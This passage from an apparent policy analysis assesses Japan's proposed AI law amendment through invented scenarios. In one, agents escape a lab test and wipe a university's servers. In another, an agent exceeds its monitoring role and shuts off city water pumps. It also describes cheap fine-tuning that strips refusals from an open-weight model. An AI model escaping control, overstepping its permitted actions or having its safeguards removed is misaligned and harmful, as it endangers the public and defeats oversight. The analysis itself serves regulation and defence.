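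That argument weakens the association's case for self-regulation. In 2025 the government had counted on Japanese companies to follow rules without penalties, and now the association was asking for a reward for doing so. Reduced liability would also shift losses from providers to victims. If Halden had followed a guideline that did not mention stray passwords, the distributor might have had to pay for the damage itself. The working group's outline does not include this protection for companies.

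The association was more successful in asking the government to hear from industry before changing the law, although the working group heard from only six AI companies. It also complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft plan, and asked for about a month. The working group finished its outline without any such consultation.

Some of the association's requests resemble Anthropic's. In January the association had asked that companies be allowed to include their disclosures on AI training data in their existing investor reports instead of on a new form.

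### Creators and supporters of stronger rules

Creators made their case to a different panel, which drew up the voluntary code on training data. On 21 April 2026, that panel considered papers from the newspaper association and from CODA, an anti-piracy group of publishers and studios, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026). Publishers, broadcasters and the record industry made their case two days later, according to the minutes of *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026).

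The newspapers and CODA had already complained about AI companies. In July 2024 the newspaper association urged the government to update the law quickly, because AI search tools were using articles without permission and giving readers less reason to visit newspapers' sites. In October 2025 CODA asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator on CODA members' works without permission.

The bill would address neither complaint, so creators could rely only on the voluntary code. But the draft code covers far more developers than the bill would, including individuals who have offered an AI system to the public. Leaving copyright to a code is defensible if cyberattacks and biological weapons are more urgent dangers, but it will disappoint many of the people who asked for penalties in the consultation on the original law.

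In their 2024 draft on AI governance, the legal experts Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues also suggested stronger rules for developers. Developers of the most important models would have outside experts test the models for safety, and would report regularly on their own compliance to the state or another body. The three named lawyers now sit on the working group, but its outline includes neither duty. Anthropic's request for half-yearly reports is closer to the 2024 proposal than the outline is.

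The outline also gives the public no right to information. Companies would report to the government, and the working group has not proposed that either publish anything. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must issue an annual summary of incident reports that does not identify the companies. Japan could do the same without revealing trade secrets, and researchers, journalists and victims' lawyers could then judge whether the new duties were working.

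## Would the new powers address the dangers that prompted them?

The government reopened the Act because of the dangers of cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and AI that behaves unexpectedly. The four invented incidents below show how far the bill would help. For it to work, the Act would have to cover the company responsible, and officials would have to learn of the danger in time and be able to issue an order that reduced it.

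| Incident | Would the Act cover the provider? | Would officials hear in time? | What could they order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal attacks a hospital with a commercial model | Yes, if the service meets both tests | Probably only after the damage | Better safeguards against the next attack |
| An attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented server | There may be no provider | Only if the victim told them | Nothing that would stop the attacker |
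| An AI escapes from a test in an American laboratory | Unclear | Only if the company or a victim told them | Perhaps nothing |
| A covered agent goes wrong at a Japanese water company | Yes | Possibly | Changes to the agent |

### A criminal with a subscription

Suppose a criminal pays for a leading American model and uses it to break into a hospital in Osaka and encrypt its records. The draft suits this case fairly well because the provider runs the model on its own servers, so it can examine the criminal's requests, close the account and keep evidence for the police.

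The government could learn of an attack too late to stop it. In September 2026, 日本時事新聞 reported that Anthropic had disclosed cases in which it cut off people misusing Claude. Russian intelligence had broken into more than 20 organisations, and the newspaper's headline put the time needed for a breach at two to three hours. Such disclosures are good evidence that a provider can detect serious misuse, but even if the provider told the government within a day, the break-in would already be over.

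A criminal can also split an attack into harmless-looking questions and ask several providers, so that no company sees the whole plan. If each provider reported its part, officials could reconstruct the plan. But the duty to report might not cover near misses, in which case a provider that blocked its part of the attack would not have to report it.

An order would mainly protect hospitals that might be targeted later. Officials could tell the provider to tighten its filters or check new customers more carefully, while the police looked for the criminal.

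### An open-weight model with nobody to command

Now suppose the criminal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The criminal is only a user, and the company that rents out the server sells computing power, not an AI service. The model's developer may have only put a file online. Nobody would have a duty to report the attack, and no provider's filter would screen the criminal's requests.

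The model may still refuse to help, but its owner can train it to comply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics chip and less than $200 to retrain Meta's model until it refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Llama 2 is old, and developers have since looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But a duty to make a model refuse harmful requests would do little once anyone could retrain it.

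日本時事新聞 reports that a member raised the problem of anonymous open-weight models at the working group's first meeting, but its account of the later outline mentions no solution. Google has proposed holding open-weight models to the same safety standards as other models. This would help only if the developer were a known company that Japan could regulate and the bill treated publishing a model as providing a service. If it didn't, a company might need safeguards on its chatbot but be free to publish the same model without them.

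Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been published, so a useful duty would have to apply before release. Google opposed that. Such a duty could also conflict with Japan's plans. At the strategy panel's first meeting, in September 2025, Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo wanted Japan to develop and publish high-quality models, according to the minutes. Fukuoka suggested making Japanese-language models open source. For now, though, few Japanese models would be powerful enough for the duty to apply.

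### An AI that escapes from a test abroad

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the obvious precedent. Suppose an American company is testing new agents in California, and they escape and wipe the servers of a university in Kyoto. The company is an AI service provider because its chatbot has millions of users in Japan, but the model that escaped isn't part of any service and has no users.

It is unclear whether the amended Act would apply to a laboratory experiment. Kyodo reported that the duties would fall on companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, which could cover one. But companies would also need a certain number of users in Japan, which would exclude a developer with no product there. For a company like OpenAI, it would depend on whether the safety duty applies to everything the company runs or only to the services it offers.

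The working group seems to have moved away from regulating laboratories. A member pointed out at the first meeting that no rules covered development and testing, but the 18 November outline limited the new rules to service providers, according to 日本時事新聞.

The drafters could cover much of this gap without regulating research in general. They could apply the duties to any high-performance AI that a covered provider develops or operates and that could cause serious harm in Japan. The company would then have to report the Kyoto incident, and officials could ask how it isolated its tests.

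Ordering the company to change those tests would be much harder, because Japanese officials could not inspect the laboratory. American authorities are better placed to supervise the company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and to send the state summaries of those assessments. An agreement to share such information might help Japan more than an order whose compliance it could not check.

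Japan's position on international agreements is less clear. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Takaichi called for closer cooperation at the French-hosted conference in November but did not sign its closing document. Japan could still exchange information with California or Washington, but it has not yet committed to common rules.

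### A covered service that goes wrong in Japan

Suppose a water company in Sendai uses a covered provider's agent to plan maintenance. The agent is only supposed to monitor the pumps, but it switches several off, leaving part of the city without water for a day. The Act would clearly apply to the provider. If a day without water counted as serious harm, the provider would have to report it, and officials could demand the agent's logs.

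But the provider might not know what had happened. Business customers often run agents inside their own systems, and some contracts forbid the provider to store customer data. The water company would have the evidence, but as a user it would have no new duty to report it. It would probably tell the authority that supervises water supply, which would then have to recognise that AI was involved and alert the officials in charge of the Act.

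Before they recommended or ordered any changes, those officials would have to know which ones to ask for.

### Why orders depend on technical judgement

Officials might tell the provider to make the agent get a person's approval before it sends any command to a pump, but an operator who receives 200 such requests in a shift may start approving them without reading them. They could instead forbid the agent to send commands at all, but this might make it useless to other customers who had used it safely. Officials would need to test the agent to choose well between these options.

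Such tests can easily mislead. Suppose the agent carries out a million tasks a month in Japan, and testers give it 1,000 ordinary tasks without seeing a fault. A statistical rule of thumb, the rule of three, gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

highest likely failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

Here the fault rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean up to 3,000 faults a month. Testers would need 300,000 runs without a fault to lower that limit to ten a month.

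Skilled testers can do much better by choosing the right tasks. If only one task in 1,000 gives the agent a chance to control a pump, there are about 1,000 such tasks a month. Testers could run 1,000 tests of that situation alone, and if they found no faults, the upper limit would be about three faults a month. But they have to know which situation to test and imitate it closely.

A provider can follow an order that is too weak and still leave the danger in place, while an order that is too strict gives the provider a good case for asking a court to annul it. If officials had relied entirely on the provider's own tests, they would have little independent evidence to show the court.

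### Can Japan AISI do this work?

Japan AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), an incorporated administrative agency. Such agencies do public work but are legally separate from the ministries that oversee them. The AI Promotion Act gives Japan AISI no powers of its own.

Much of the institute's published work is guidance, including guides to red teaming and to what companies should evaluate. It also helps two ministries run the review of the *AI Guidelines for Business*, evaluates models, and took part in the joint tests of 2025. This work is useful preparation, but a general guide gives officials no evidence about a particular company's agent.

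The institute's supporters have long wanted it to grow. At the strategy panel's first meeting, Fukuoka said it needed more staff and money, and suggested discussing third-party certification of AI. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for AI strategy, called strengthening its functions extremely important. Its director, Akiko Murakami, wanted it to be the command centre for Japan's AI safety strategy, according to the minutes. She had an interest in a larger role, but Kihara's request in October 2026 to strengthen the institute suggests the government also thought it was too weak.

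The 18 November outline would expand the institute's role but does not specify how far. If the institute assessed the performance of AI products, as Faisal reported, its results could determine which companies had to obey the law. It would have to test each important new model soon after release and defend its findings against companies with far more computing power.

Testing would also require access to the models. None of the five items in the outline clearly requires a provider to hand over a model for testing. Report collection would give officials information about a model, but not necessarily the model itself. The institute's staff can use a public service as any customer can, but the service's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do. Testers would learn more from a version without those safeguards, and they could prevent more harm if they received it before release. Under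 the present outline, they would probably need the company's consent both to get that version and to get it early.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, tests AI models without a legal power to demand access to them. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, with the companies' consent. The institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies and published its testing software, Inspect, for others to use. Companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who can find faults the companies missed, but a company can withdraw its consent if it dislikes the results.

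Japan, by contrast, would acquire legal powers before it had comparable expertise. That could still work if the government hired testers before the duties took effect. Japan could follow the example of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency, another incorporated administrative agency. Its specialists review new medicines and inspect factories, while the health ministry decides on approvals and issues orders. Much of the agency's income comes from the fees it charges companies for reviews. Japan AISI could likewise test AI models for a fee and leave the orders to the Cabinet Office.

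### Where information would help more than orders

Reports could be useful even where officials have nobody they can give orders to. If a provider reported that criminals had used its model to find a flaw in the remote-access equipment of many Japanese hospitals, officials could warn every hospital, and the manufacturer could fix the flaw. The fix would work as well against an attacker with an open-weight model. Reports about the best commercial models would also give officials some warning of what open-weight models might soon be able to do.

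This is the best argument for the bill despite its gaps, but it is an argument for earlier reporting than the outline clearly requires. Officials could invite providers to report near misses, and promise not to use those reports against them. Aviation authorities learn about many small errors this way, because pilots can report them with little fear of punishment.

Japan can also better protect the systems that attackers target. In November 2026 the government announced a cybersecurity package worth $63 million, or about 10 billion yen. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a team that would use AI to look for vulnerabilities, along with better threat intelligence and faster responses to incidents. These measures would help defenders regardless of which model an attacker used.

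The Diet also passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. It requires operators of essential infrastructure to report cyber intrusions, and it allows the police and the Self-Defence Forces to disable servers used in serious attacks, usually with the approval of an independent commission. Japan could use these powers to stop the attacker with the rented server, if officials can find the server in time. They would be much less suitable for agents that had escaped from an American laboratory, because officials would do better to contact the company than to attack its computers.

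### What the guidelines could add

The *AI Guidelines for Business* already apply to many of the companies and systems that the bill would leave out. Officials admit the current advice on AI agents is basic and poorly organised. At a meeting on 30 October, they proposed sorting the measures for agents into six groups, including access rights, control of autonomous actions, and links with other services. They also proposed assigning tasks to developers, providers and users, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The table gives three examples.

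| Aim | Developer | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can reach | Restrict the data the model refers to | Give it the fewest possible rights to use tools | Check regularly that it stays within its rights |
| Stop abnormal behaviour | Build in a mechanism that halts the agent | Monitor the whole service | Decide in advance how to stop it |
| Keep a person involved | Design the model for human approval | Build approval requests into the service | Decide who approves what |

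In the Sendai case, the water company would have had advice on checking the agent's rights and stopping it. For robots and other physical systems, the proposals include emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software. Similarly, a separate switch could keep a pump running whatever the agent did.

The proposals may still change before the ministries publish the update in March 2027. In a survey of companies in five industry associations in late 2025, 81 per cent knew of the guidelines but only 46 per cent used them, compared with 79 and 40 per cent a year earlier. One of the five was the Japan Deep Learning Association, so the figures may well be lower among ordinary companies. 日本時事新聞 doubted that small firms and local governments could manage all the tasks proposed for users, such as regularly checking an agent's logs.

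The government could make some of this advice compulsory for its own staff. The Digital Agency is considering adding the revised passages on agents to its rules for ministries. It has also proposed that an official confirm any action an agent cannot undo, such as transferring money.
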